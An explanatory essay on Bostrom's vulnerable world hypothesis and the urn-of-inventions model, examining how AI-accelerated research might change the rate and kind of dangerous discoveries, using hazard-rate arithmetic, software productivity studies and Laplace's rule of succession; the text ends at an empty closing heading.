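# The vulnerable world hypothesis and unforeseen risks from AI-accelerated discovery

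## The urn of inventions and the vulnerable world hypothesis

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world becomes far better at policing individuals and at settling matters between states. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea and first stated it precisely in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), but the worry is older. The EA Forum entry *Vulnerable world hypothesis* names Bertrand Russell as a forerunner. In 1945, after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, he wondered in the House of Lords whether a scientific society can survive or must destroy itself.

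Russell was concerned with one technology, Bostrom with technologies in general, especially those that nobody has invented yet. If AI systems do part of the work of discovery, humanity may invent these technologies sooner, and may invent different ones than it otherwise would.

### Drawing from the urn

Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from a very large urn. The balls are possible ideas, discoveries and inventions, and their colour represents how harmful they are. White balls are beneficial, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed blessings. A black ball is a technology that invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it. "Technology" is used broadly here to include scientific ideas, ways of organizing institutions, and ideologies.

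Most of the balls drawn so far have been white. The world's population has grown about a thousandfold in ten thousand years, and incomes and life expectancy have risen over the last two centuries. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy. By definition, a black ball destroys the civilization that invents it. European ships and weapons were a catastrophe for the peoples of the Americas and Australia, but they were not a black ball, because the societies that built them survived.

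The worrying part is that people can take balls out of the urn but cannot put them back. In Bostrom's words, "We can invent but we cannot un-invent." He shows what that would mean with a thought experiment he calls "easy nukes".

In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read in a newspaper that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, he went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. An atomic bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard and expensive to make. But suppose physics had been different, and anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

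Szilard would have wanted to keep this secret. But to persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why, and each explanation would have spread the secret further. Suppose he had reached President Roosevelt, as he did in reality with Einstein's help, and the United States had banned nuclear physics outside guarded laboratories. The physicists shut out of their field would have tried to guess the reason, and some of those who guessed correctly would have told others. Scientists abroad would have made the same discovery independently.

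The government could try to restrict the materials instead. No civilization can give up metal, but the government could ban glass and confiscate batteries. Shards would still litter the landscape for years, and people would hide what they had. In Bostrom's optimistic version of the story, the survivors live without electricity or glass, many cities lie empty, and the state relies on informers, police raids and on-the-spot executions. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build another bomb. Even then the knowledge survives, and people could use it again once they relearn how to make sheet glass and generators.

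This story requires no unusual foolishness and only a few wicked people. The outcome depends on a fact about atoms that physicists could discover only by doing the physics. In the real world that fact was fortunate, and nuclear weapons were a grey ball.

### The hypothesis and its conditions

Put informally, the hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. Bostrom's exact version is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain a set of capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization sufficiently exits what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. Because he writes of a *set* of capabilities, several inventions might together do what none of them would do alone. He gives no date or probability. Someone who accepts the hypothesis could expect the danger next year or in a thousand years, so the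 hypothesis alone is not enough to determine how much harm a faster pace of invention would do.

The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it is now, and it has three features. First, states have limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. Second, the capacity for global governance is limited, with no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states when their vital security interests are at stake. Third, people's motives vary widely. Many actors pursue money, power or comfort, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would act in ways that destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly themselves.

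Whether a ball is black depends on these conditions as well as on the discovery itself. A discovery that ruins a semi-anarchic world might do little damage in a world with different institutions.

Bostrom also defines civilizational devastation as any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent that lasts longer than a decade. With about eight billion people alive, 15 per cent is about 1.2 billion deaths. As a share of population, that is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu. For the economic threshold, he uses the Great Depression as a comparison. It cut world output by perhaps 15 per cent at most, and most of the loss was recovered in a few years.

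In a stricter version, the existential-risk vulnerable world hypothesis, the default outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Bostrom works mainly with the lower threshold because he wants to know what could justify drastic changes in policing and world order, and a disaster well short of extinction might justify them. Evidence for the ordinary hypothesis is therefore not automatically evidence for the existential one, because a technology that could kill a billion people would meet his standard for devastation but might leave most of humanity able to recover.

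Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Even if it is true, civilization is not necessarily doomed, because the hypothesis predicts devastation only if technological development continues and the semi-anarchic condition persists. Bostrom discusses ways of changing either, chiefly through much stronger policing and global governance.

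### Four types of vulnerability

Easy nukes are the example of a **Type-1** vulnerability: a technology so destructive and so easy to use that people in the apocalyptic residual make devastation extremely likely. The more destructive the technology is, the less easy to use it has to be to create this vulnerability. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, terrorism would become much worse, but most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead spend the year making a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, one success anywhere would be enough, and Bostrom thinks civilization would probably fall within a few years. He points out that the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons.

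If anyone could make a city-destroying bomb, the danger to civilization would come from the number of attackers. Almost no one could destroy civilization alone, since that would mean carrying hundreds of bombs to hundreds of cities without getting caught. But Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the part of the residual that no threat of punishment would deter. In a population of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people, and they would not need to coordinate. The estimate is rough and not based on a survey, but even if it were ten times too high, there would still be hundreds of attackers.

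Destruction can also become likely without becoming easier, if powerful actors gain stronger reasons to cause it. In a **Type-2a** vulnerability, such actors can devastate civilization and face incentives to do so. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s both the United States and the Soviet Union had a reasonably secure second-strike capability, meaning either could absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate. Missile submarines helped especially, because planners believed that no attacker could find them all. Before the mid-1960s, American war plans had leaned much more toward striking first in a crisis.

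Bostrom then imagines different technology, in which submarines are easy to track, one warhead's explosion destroys other warheads over a much wider radius, and missile launches are very hard to detect. A country that struck first would destroy the other side and would survive, or believe it would survive, more or less unharmed. Each government knows this is also true of the other, so fear alone could start the war. The scenario involves ordinary governments with ordinary motives, and there may be only two of them.

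In a **Type-2b** vulnerability, many actors each have an incentive to do something slightly damaging, and the damage adds up to devastation even though nobody has a devastating weapon. Bostrom's example is "worse global warming". He cites typical projections of 3 to 4.5°C of warming by 2100 without significant action on emissions, then imagines that the climate is several times more sensitive and the rise is 15 or 20°C. People would burn fuel for the same reasons as now. To show how weak the temptation could be, he imagines a private action that saves each person some fraction of a year's income but devastates civilization if half the world takes it. He suspects that saving less than 1 per cent of a year's income might be enough to tempt half the world.

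In a **Type-0** vulnerability, a technology carries a hidden risk, and the default result of discovering the technology is accidental devastation, even without malice or bad incentives. The history behind this type begins in 1942, when Edward Teller, one of the Manhattan Project's physicists, realized that a nuclear explosion would produce temperatures never before seen on Earth, which might start a self-sustaining fusion reaction in the air or the oceans. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the Los Alamos laboratory, ordered calculations.

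For a fire to spread through the atmosphere, fusing nitrogen nuclei would have to release energy faster than the heated air lost it as radiation. In a 1946 report quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, three of the project's scientists summarized the calculations, which found that the losses always outweigh the gains, so no self-propagating reaction is likely to start. The Trinity test of July 1945 had already borne out the calculations. Bostrom notes that the three scientists still called further work highly desirable, because the argument was complex and its experimental basis unsatisfactory.

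Bostrom illustrates how such calculations can go wrong with Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954. The designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, within a range of 4 to 8, but got 15. They had assumed that only one of the two lithium isotopes in the fuel, lithium-6, would contribute to the reaction, but lithium-7 contributed even more. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* also attributes the error to a misjudgement of the lithium fuel, although the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) says that exactly how and why the scientists erred is still classified. Fallout contaminated 23 Japanese fishermen and exposed some 665 islanders to excessive radiation. Bostrom remarks that we may be lucky that the physicists were wrong about Bravo and not about whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

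The comparison is a little unfair to the physicists. *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), an official history of the test, found that 15 megatons "was not a total surprise". At the request of the test's scientific staff, the designers had calculated an upper limit that high and sent it on 18 February. They didn't expect such a yield, but safety planning was to allow for it. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, had already set safe distances for aircraft using his own, still higher limit. The designers' best estimate was too low by a factor of two and a half, but the yield stayed, only just, within their worst case. The calculation about the atmosphere was designed as a worst case. The physicists deliberately exaggerated how readily nitrogen would react, and still found that the reaction would die out. Castle Bravo is good evidence that experts' best guesses can miss badly.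 It is weaker evidence against their worst cases, although a worst case covers only the mechanisms somebody has thought of.

Bostrom does not regard atmospheric ignition as a clean example of Type-0 either. Suppose the physicists had found a 1 per cent chance of igniting the air and had needed ten more years of study to be sure. The project's leaders might have gone ahead anyway, for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. The disaster would then have come partly from rivalry, which would make it a Type-2a case in which the harm was possible rather than certain. Type-0 requires that the people in charge would have gone ahead even if fully coordinated, because they mistakenly believed that the benefits outweighed the harms.

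"Surprising strangelets" fits better. In this scenario, a high-energy physics experiment starts a process that converts ordinary matter into strange matter and destroys the planet. Physicists have analysed the possibility and put its chance at practically nil. Bostrom argues that if the disaster did happen, the most likely reason would be a hidden flaw in the analysis, not a one-in-a-trillion accident. The probability that the experts have made a mistake can be far larger than the probability of disaster they calculate.

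### How long a vulnerability lasts

In the easy-nukes scenario, the vulnerability begins when somebody discovers the simple method. It ends when a protective technology makes it affordable to stop nuclear explosions from doing unacceptable damage, or when technology regresses so far that people can no longer produce the explosions. Forgetting how to make bombs might not be enough, since a society could still have a stockpile. If no protection is possible and technology doesn't regress, the world stays vulnerable permanently.

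A vulnerability is stabilized, rather than closed, when the world has moved far enough out of the semi-anarchic condition to keep anyone from causing the catastrophe. The dangerous capability remains, and there may be no defence against its effects. For example, if every state gave up nuclear weapons and accepted intrusive inspections, the world would be stabilized against a safe first strike, even though engineers would still know how to build the warheads.

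Time matters here because an open vulnerability may go on threatening for as long as it stays open. Bostrom observes that even a month's delay in a dangerous invention could be important if the technology brings a significant risk each month until defences are ready. The standard name for a risk of this kind is a **hazard rate**: the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. **Cumulative risk** is the probability that it happens at any time within a stated period. With a constant hazard of 0.1 per cent a year, the cumulative risk over a century is

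1 − (1 − 0.001)^100 ≈ 0.095, or about 9.5 per cent.

The expression in brackets is the chance of getting through one year safely. Raising it to the hundredth power gives the chance of getting through a hundred such years, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the cumulative risk. A vulnerability that stayed open for only ten years, at 1 per cent a year, would carry almost the same cumulative risk as the hundred-year case, about 9.6 per cent.

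### Risks that are on nobody's list

An **unforeseen risk** is a risk from a technology or process that nobody has yet conceived of or listed. The easy-nukes method, had it existed, would have been one before 1933. An unforeseen risk might be quite probable without anyone knowing. A risk can also be foreseen but extremely improbable, like the strangelet disaster, which physicists have named and studied.

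Anyone who lists possible catastrophes with a probability for each (nuclear war, an engineered pandemic and so on) therefore needs a **catch-all entry** for the probability of everything not on the list. Leaving it out sets that probability to zero, which anyone who takes the vulnerable world hypothesis seriously has a reason not to do. Choosing the right probability is much harder, because an analyst can study how a known pathogen spreads but not how a technology that nobody has imagined would cause harm. The only evidence is indirect, such as how often people invent things and how often inventions have turned out to be dangerous, which correspond in the urn model to the rate of draws and the share of dangerous balls.

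### Two ways AI enters the model

Bostrom's paper treats AI chiefly as an invention drawn from the urn. He lists it among the technologies that might one day produce a situation like the safe first strike. He also describes a race to build machine superintelligence in which the leading developer must either launch a system before it is safe or lose the lead to a rival willing to take greater risks.

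AI could also do some of the drawing from the urn. If AI systems carry out research faster, or carry out more of it at once, the world will make more discoveries per year. The discoveries may also be different, because an AI-directed search may favour fields, methods or designs that human researchers would have left alone. These discoveries may be dangerous more or less often than the ones humans would have made.

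In the simplest version of the model, the yearly hazard from new inventions is approximately the number of draws per year times the chance that a draw is black, as long as the result is small. AI can change both numbers. The *rate multiplier* is how many times as many draws the world makes per year with AI as without it. The *selection multiplier* is how many times as likely a draw is to be black when AI directs the search. With invented figures, ten times as many draws, each half as likely to be black, would make the hazard five times as high. In Bostrom's original urn, the colour of each ball is a complete surprise, so nobody can use it to choose what to draw. He later gives the balls textures that hint at their colour, which allows a search to aim for safer balls or more dangerous ones.

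## What counts as one draw

Multiplying the number of draws by the chance that a draw is black requires deciding what counts as one draw. Bostrom counts ideas, discoveries and inventions as balls, which includes both passing thoughts and finished machines. For nuclear weapons, the draw could be Szilard's idea of the chain reaction in 1933, the first bomb's explosion in 1945, the first Soviet test in 1949, or the peak of the superpowers' arsenals at about 70,000 warheads in 1986.

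### Ideas, papers, inventions and technologies

Ideas come before papers and patents, but nobody can count them, since most leave no record and lead to nothing. Papers and patents are easier to count, but the count misses any discovery that is kept completely secret, and people sometimes hide the discoveries that worry them most. Szilard persuaded some of his colleagues not to publish on fission, and Bostrom notes that a 1951 law lets American defence agencies block a patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret.

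A working invention is something that does its job at least once, as the Trinity device did. Counting working inventions gives too little weight to improvements that change who can use an old one. Bostrom's example is laser isotope separation, a method of enriching uranium. If it let people make bomb material with less energy or on a smaller site, it would weaken one of the main barriers to getting a bomb, even though it would not add a new kind of weapon.

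A deployed technology is one that people use on some scale. This is the natural unit for benefits, because a vaccine that stays in a laboratory freezer protects almost nobody. For harms, the right unit depends on the type of vulnerability. A Type-0 accident can happen the first time an experiment works, whereas "worse global warming" needs billions of users. Type-1 vulnerabilities fall in between. Bostrom allows that a dangerous technology might at first require special equipment and expert training, and so not yet resemble easy nukes when it is discovered, then take several years to become simple enough for an average person.

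The last candidate is a level of capability, meaning what people can do by any means. Bostrom uses this unit in his formal definition but not in his metaphor.

### From balls to capabilities

The formal definition covers dangers that arise from a combination of capabilities, because it refers to a *set* of them, but the metaphor of a single black ball does not.

The safe first strike is an example of this, since it requires both trackable submarines and undetectable missile launches. Bostrom adds that a milder version is happening in reality, as advances in remote sensing, data processing, AI, drones and delivery systems threaten to undermine nuclear deterrence, particularly for states with small arsenals. Someone who inspected each of these advances as it came out of the urn would not have found a black ball.

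The number of possible combinations also grows faster than the number of inventions. Among *n* inventions there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so ten inventions make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. The next ten inventions after the hundredth add another 1,045. If each pair had the same small chance of being dangerous, those ten would add about 23 times as many dangerous pairs, on average, as the first ten did, even if none of them was unusual on its own. The chance that a draw is black would then rise with the number of balls already drawn.

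People can also lose a capability if technology regresses, but they can't put a ball back in the urn. Two inventions that give people the same ability count as two balls but one capability, though the second may make it cheaper.

One of Bostrom's scenarios shows how hard it can be to identify the draw. A leading biology laboratory publishes an article, and a week later a blogger looking for readers explains a clever way for anybody to use the result to cause mass destruction. A count of papers would include the article and probably miss the blog post, although the capability did not exist until the blog post appeared. The risk is more accurately described as the chance that the next discovery *completes* a dangerous set than as the chance that it is a black ball. The urn is a convenient simplification that works best for discoveries like easy nukes, where one insight is enough.

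### Why draws are not independent

In the simplest version of the urn model, each draw has the same independent chance of producing a black ball, so risk accumulates over draws as it does over years under a constant hazard. If we assume, for illustration, a chance of 0.1 per cent per draw, the chance of at least one black ball in a thousand draws is 63 per cent.

Bostrom gives several reasons why real discoveries do not work this way. Strings or elastic bands join some of the balls, so pulling one out drags others along. The urn is also tubular, because some technologies have to come before others; for example, no society is likely to use jet planes and flint axes together. And a crowd of researchers, rather than one careful hand, reaches in for money, fame and citations.

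The elastic bands can greatly change the chance of drawing a black ball. Suppose the thousand balls come out in a hundred strings of ten, and every string is either entirely black or entirely harmless. If each string has a 0.1 per cent chance of being black, the expected number of black balls is still one. But the chance of drawing any falls from 63 per cent to 9.5 per cent, because black balls now come in tens. If the world did draw one, it would face ten dangerous technologies at once.

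The tube limits what extra effort can achieve. Ten more laboratories can search the part of the urn already within reach, but they cannot take a ball that is still behind another. Several people may also go after the same ball, making more attempts than discoveries. A researcher who refuses to work on something dangerous therefore may not prevent its discovery. Bostrom answers that the refusal still delays it a little, and that a scientist whose work made no difference to the timing of a discovery would be wasting money anyway.

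In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), the economist Martin Weitzman models new ideas as combinations of old ones, so the supply of possible ideas soon grows faster than anyone could use it. Economic growth is then limited by the capacity to turn promising combinations into something usable. If this is right, the world never runs short of balls, and what matters is how many of them people can develop into technologies.

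*The dynamics of correlated novelties* (Tria, Loreto and colleagues, 2013) models a related idea with an urn that can be run by hand. The model starts from biologist Stuart Kauffman's "adjacent possible", the set of things one step away from what already exists. Each step brings new things within reach. Colours in this urn only distinguish one item from another and do not indicate harm.

The rule has three parts:

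1. Draw a ball at random and write down its colour.
2. Put it back with ρ extra balls of the same colour. This represents the tendency to reuse what is familiar.
3. If the colour has never come up before, also add ν + 1 balls, each of a different, entirely new colour.

Take ρ = 2 and ν = 1, so that each draw adds two copies and each novelty also adds two new colours. Start with two balls, A and B. One possible run is:

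| Step | Ball drawn | New? | Urn afterwards | Chance that the next draw is new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | A, B | 2 in 2 |
| 1 | A | yes | 3 A, B, C, D | 3 in 6 |
| 2 | A | no | 5 A, B, C, D | 3 in 8 |
| 3 | C | yes | 5 A, B, 3 C, D, E, F | 4 in 12 |
| 4 | E | yes | 5 A, B, 3 C, D, 3 E, F, G, H | 5 in 16 |

E was not in the urn at the start and became possible only because somebody drew A and then C. If E is the dangerous technology, A and C may look harmless, so inspecting them for danger would not help much. The number of undrawn colours rises from two to five, but the chance that the next draw is a new colour falls from 100 per cent to about 31 per cent, because balls of familiar colours accumulate faster.

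How many novelties ten times more draws produce depends on ρ and ν. Let *N* be the number of draws so far and *D* the number of different colours drawn. When ρ is larger than ν, the chance that the next draw is a novelty, after many draws, is approximately (ν/ρ) × (*D*/*N*), so *D* grows in proportion to *N* raised to the power ν/ρ. With the numbers in the table, that is the square root of *N*, so ten times as many draws eventually give only about 3.2 times as many different colours. If ν is larger than ρ, they give about ten times as many. *Dynamics on expanding spaces* (2017) compares this urn with an older one by Hoppe, in which new colours appear but none makes another more likely. Growth in Hoppe's urn is logarithmic, so multiplying the draws by ten only adds a fixed number of novelties.

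Tria and colleagues tested their model on Wikipedia edits, website tags, words in texts and songs in online music catalogues. In all four, novelties became rarer as the sequence went on, and related items clustered together more than they did after random reshuffling. But a "novelty" in these data might be a song that one listener had not heard before, which is very different from a new weapon or vaccine. They describe the extension to technology as speculation, and their model does not represent how recombination works. The results make it plausible that discoveries trigger one another, but they do not provide values of ρ and ν for science.

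### Can one ball change the colour of another?

If draws are independent and random, no technology can make another one safer. A critic can object that this is obviously false and contradicts Bostrom's own account, in which a vulnerability closes when somebody develops an affordable protection. If the protection had come first, the vulnerability would never have opened. Protections against an engineered pandemic, for instance, might be better vaccines, better masks or a stronger immune system, and general wealth would help people pay for them.

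Bostrom's changes to the urn answer only part of this objection. Elastic bands allow a danger and its remedy to come out together, and the tube allows one to come before the other. But the bands, the tube and the textures that hint at a ball's colour all leave that colour unchanged. To answer the objection fully, a ball's colour would have to depend on what people have already drawn. The formal definition allows for this, since protective technologies affect whether the capabilities in the world make devastation likely. The objection therefore succeeds against the simple urn but not against the hypothesis.

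The critic could also argue that if every black ball has an antidote somewhere in the urn, it may be safer to draw many balls at once, because the danger and its antidote might be drawn together. This argument depends heavily on what counts as one draw. Suppose researchers publish the recipe for a pathogen and the design of a vaccine on the same day. If a draw is a published paper, the danger and the antidote arrive together. But if a draw is a deployed technology, the pathogen may arrive first, because it may need only one release while the vaccine needs factories, trials and several billion doses. The critic could reply that a vaccine too slow or too expensive to stop the pathogen is not an antidote. That reply rescues the argument only by assuming that a sufficiently cheap and quick protection exists for every danger, which is what the critic needed to show.

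A large surplus of harmless inventions would not show it either, because most of them don't protect against any particular danger. Bostrom explicitly leaves open the possibility that no technology can protect against some vulnerabilities. In the triggering urn, an antidote may also enter only after somebody has drawn the danger, if researchers have to understand a threat before they can design a defence against it. In that case, no amount of parallel drawing would put the antidote first.

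### AI multiplies some units more than others

Software is the field where AI has changed work the most so far, and its output is unusually easy to count at several stages. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The tools were of three kinds: autocomplete, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that work on a task alone. The combined effect of adopting all three was:

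| What is counted | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 1.3 |

The same developers, with the same tools, were therefore either seventeen times as productive or 30 per cent more productive, depending on how output is measured. Even the 30 per cent gain may disappear if the measure is how much people use the software. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them, and the data are not enough to determine which.

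Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to weak links. People still have to review the code, fit it into a product and release it, and more code is a poor substitute for that work. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, where zero would mean that they are useful only in fixed proportions. In a simplified version of their model, with a single stage in which AI output and human effort have equal weight, doubling the AI output alone raises the result by 21 per cent. Multiplying it by ten raises the result by 26 per cent, and making it infinite adds almost nothing more. The result can exceed that limit only if people get faster too, or if AI takes over their part of the work.

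Most of this evidence comes from developers who chose to adopt the tools, and the study covers little of the software that companies write for internal use. The ratios may also differ in chemistry or biology. Still, one would expect the same direction wherever a discovery must pass through several stages and AI speeds up the early ones most.

Even a single unit can have several rate multipliers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year. The company reached the target after ten months. By April 2026, total pull requests were 3.1 times their early 2025 level, and pull requests per active developer were 2.09 times their earlier level. Some of that rise might have happened anyway, and the main estimate of AI's contribution,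 based on comparing developers with colleagues in the same month, was a factor of 1.46.

The number of people reviewing the code grew by only half. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed, which is some evidence that quality held up. They also checked whether developers were gaming the target, for example by splitting their work into smaller pieces, but found that the pieces had grown. None of these checks measures how much the added code accomplished.

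There is even less agreement about what to count in mathematics. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company had posed about 4,000 problems and grouped the manuscripts into 372 families, each of which may contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. The release might therefore count as 722 draws or as 372. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published what it considered significant enough, so the total also depends on the company's judgement.

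The count began to change the next day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. The error was in one paper, and the other two were withdrawn because they were related to it, so the manuscripts are not independent draws either. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), about 42 per cent of the main results have a proof that a computer can check. Such a check can catch logical errors, but it does not show that a result is new or important.

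A correct result may also be of little use until people understand it. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician recounts that a senior colleague found a solution to one of his favourite problems in the collection but could not make sense of the paper. In the triggering urn, such a result may be a ball that adds no new ones for human researchers, though another AI system might be able to build on it. A proof is also several steps from a technology, and most of these proofs will never lead to one.

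AI could also multiply research effort, but even before AI, results did not rise in proportion to effort. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated that keeping up the regular doubling of transistors on a computer chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Productivity per researcher therefore fell sharply when measured by percentage growth, though it would have risen sharply if measured by transistors added, because each doubling adds more transistors than all the earlier ones together. The finding is a good reason not to expect ten times the effort to bring ten times the progress, but it does not by itself give the rate at which new capabilities appear.

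The choice of unit can change an estimate of danger considerably. Suppose AI multiplied the number of scientific papers by ten and the number of usable technologies by 1.3. One analyst multiplies the old chance that a paper leads to a black ball by the new number of papers, and concludes that the hazard is ten times as high. Another does the same with technologies and concludes that it is 1.3 times as high. Their estimates differ by a factor of almost eight, although they agree on the facts. The first analyst's mistake is to use the old chance per paper when AI has changed how often a paper leads to a usable technology. A rate multiplier needs a unit, and the chance of danger has to use the same unit, measured under the same conditions.

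The smallest multiplier measures usable technologies, which are what affect the world, but it could be too low for some dangerous discoveries. The gap between research output and usable technology could be much narrower for these than for beneficial discoveries, because some of the bottlenecks in software are requirements of good products. Somebody writing a destructive program does not need a colleague's approval, a polished release or satisfied customers, and may need the program to work only once. The gap could be nearly as wide for other dangerous discoveries, such as a pathogen, because making one would still require materials, equipment and practical skill, which faster writing does not provide.

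## What the absence of a black ball so far shows

In the urn model, the risk depends on the number of draws and the chance that each draw is black. The only direct evidence about that chance is that people have made a great many draws and none has been black. Bostrom attributes this to luck, but it is also some evidence that black balls are rare. The strength of that evidence depends on prior beliefs about the urn and on whether future draws resemble past ones.

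### From past draws to future draws

Suppose an unknown share *p* of the balls is black, and each draw independently has that chance of being black. Suppose also that every value of *p* from 0 to 1 seems equally plausible before anyone draws, which statisticians call a uniform prior. For a given *p*, the chance of *N* harmless draws in a row is (1 − *p*)^*N*. The average of this over all values of *p* is

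∫₀¹ (1 − *p*)^*N* d*p* = 1/(*N* + 1).

By the same calculation, the chance of *N* + *m* harmless draws in a row is 1/(*N* + *m* + 1). Dividing the second result by the first gives the chance that the next *m* draws are harmless, given that the first *N* were:

(*N* + 1)/(*N* + *m* + 1).

With *m* = 1 this is (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2), the rule of succession of the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. *The Rule of Succession* (Zabell, 1989) describes Laplace's own example, the sunrise. Laplace took recorded history to be 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, and put the odds that the sun would rise again at 1,826,214 to one.

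After a thousand harmless inventions, the rule gives a 1 in 1,002 chance that the next one is black. But the chance of at least one black ball in the next thousand is 1,000/2,001, or almost exactly 50 per cent. This chance is so high despite the perfect record because a thousand harmless draws rule out large shares of black balls but not a share of one in a thousand, which would still produce such a run 37 per cent of the time. A share that small would make a black ball quite likely in the next thousand draws.

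Laplace's rule also holds for an urn with a limited number of balls, whatever its size, when balls are not put back, as inventions are not. Zabell explains that the philosopher C. D. Broad derived this result in 1918, as two Swiss mathematicians had in 1799. The chance that the urn contains no black ball, however, does depend on its size. If the urn holds *n* balls and the first *N* drawn were harmless, that chance is (*N* + 1)/(*n* + 1). After a thousand harmless draws from an urn of a million, it is only 0.1 per cent. Anyone who starts with a uniform prior has therefore almost assumed the informal version of the vulnerable world hypothesis before seeing any evidence.

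### When the choice of unit cancels out

For large *N*, the chance that the next *m* draws are all harmless is approximately 1/(1 + *m*/*N*), which depends only on the ratio of future draws to past ones. If the next thirty years add a tenth as many draws as all of history, the risk of drawing a black ball is about 9 per cent, whether history contains a thousand technologies or a million papers. The disagreement about what counts as one draw therefore seems not to affect the estimate.

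When there are few draws, the estimate still depends somewhat on how they are counted. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, imagine two seismologists in a region that has gone ten years without an earthquake. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets a 2/3 chance of another quiet decade. Her assistant treats it as ten trials and gets 11/21, or about 52 per cent. They disagree because a uniform prior on the chance of an earthquake per decade is a different belief from a uniform prior on the chance per year. Before looking at any data, she gives a quiet decade a chance of 1/2 and he gives it 1/11. Sevilla and Erdil recommend dividing the time into ever shorter trials and using the limit, which gives a chance of 1/(1 + *t*/*T*) that the quiet continues, where *T* is the time observed and *t* the time ahead.

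AI can make the estimate depend on the choice of unit again, even when *N* is large, because the unit cancels only if AI multiplies every kind of future draw by the same factor. If the multipliers from the earlier invented case, ten for papers and 1.3 for usable technologies, applied to the next thirty years, the ratio *m*/*N* would rise from 0.1 to 1 for papers but only to 0.13 for technologies. The estimated risk would then be 50 per cent counting papers and 11.5 per cent counting technologies.

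### If black balls are probably rare

The uniform prior is hard to defend for a technology that destroys civilization. It makes a share of black balls between 0 and 0.0001 as plausible as one between 0.3456 and 0.3457. *Rethinking Laplace’s Rule of Succession* objects that many processes succeed only in rare cases, so tiny probabilities deserve more weight. The prior also implies a 50 per cent chance that the first draw is black, which is why *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* warns that the rule typically overestimates the chance of unprecedented events.

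A Beta prior allows for rarity. It gives each share *p* a weight proportional to *p*^(*a* − 1) × (1 − *p*)^(*b* − 1). With *a* = *b* = 1 the weights are all equal, which is the uniform prior again. Making *a* smaller moves the weight towards urns with very few black balls. After *N* harmless draws, the chance that the next one is black is *a*/(*a* + *b* + *N*), as if somebody had started the count with *a* imaginary black balls and *b* imaginary harmless ones. Multiplying the chances of successive harmless draws gives, for large *N*, a chance of approximately

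(*N*/(*N* + *m*))^*a*

that all of the next *m* are harmless. Only the ratio *m*/*N* matters here too. The table shows the risk of at least one black ball in a period that would normally add a tenth as many draws as all of history, and the risk if AI makes ten times as many draws in that period.

| Value of *a* | Risk at the normal rate | Risk with ten times the draws |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 50% |
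| 0.5 | 4.7% | 29% |
| 0.1 | 0.95% | 6.7% |
| 0.01 | 0.095% | 0.69% |

Making ten times as many draws raises the risk only by a factor of between 5.5 and about 7, because if the first extra draws are harmless, they are further evidence that black balls are rare, and later draws look a little safer.

The choice of *a* affects the risk far more than the rate does. Lowering *a* from 1 to 0.01 reduces the risk at the normal rate almost a hundredfold. We can't use the record to choose *a*, because a thousand harmless draws are about as likely with *a* = 0.001 as with *a* = 0.01, although the risks differ by a factor of ten.

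### If there may be no black ball at all

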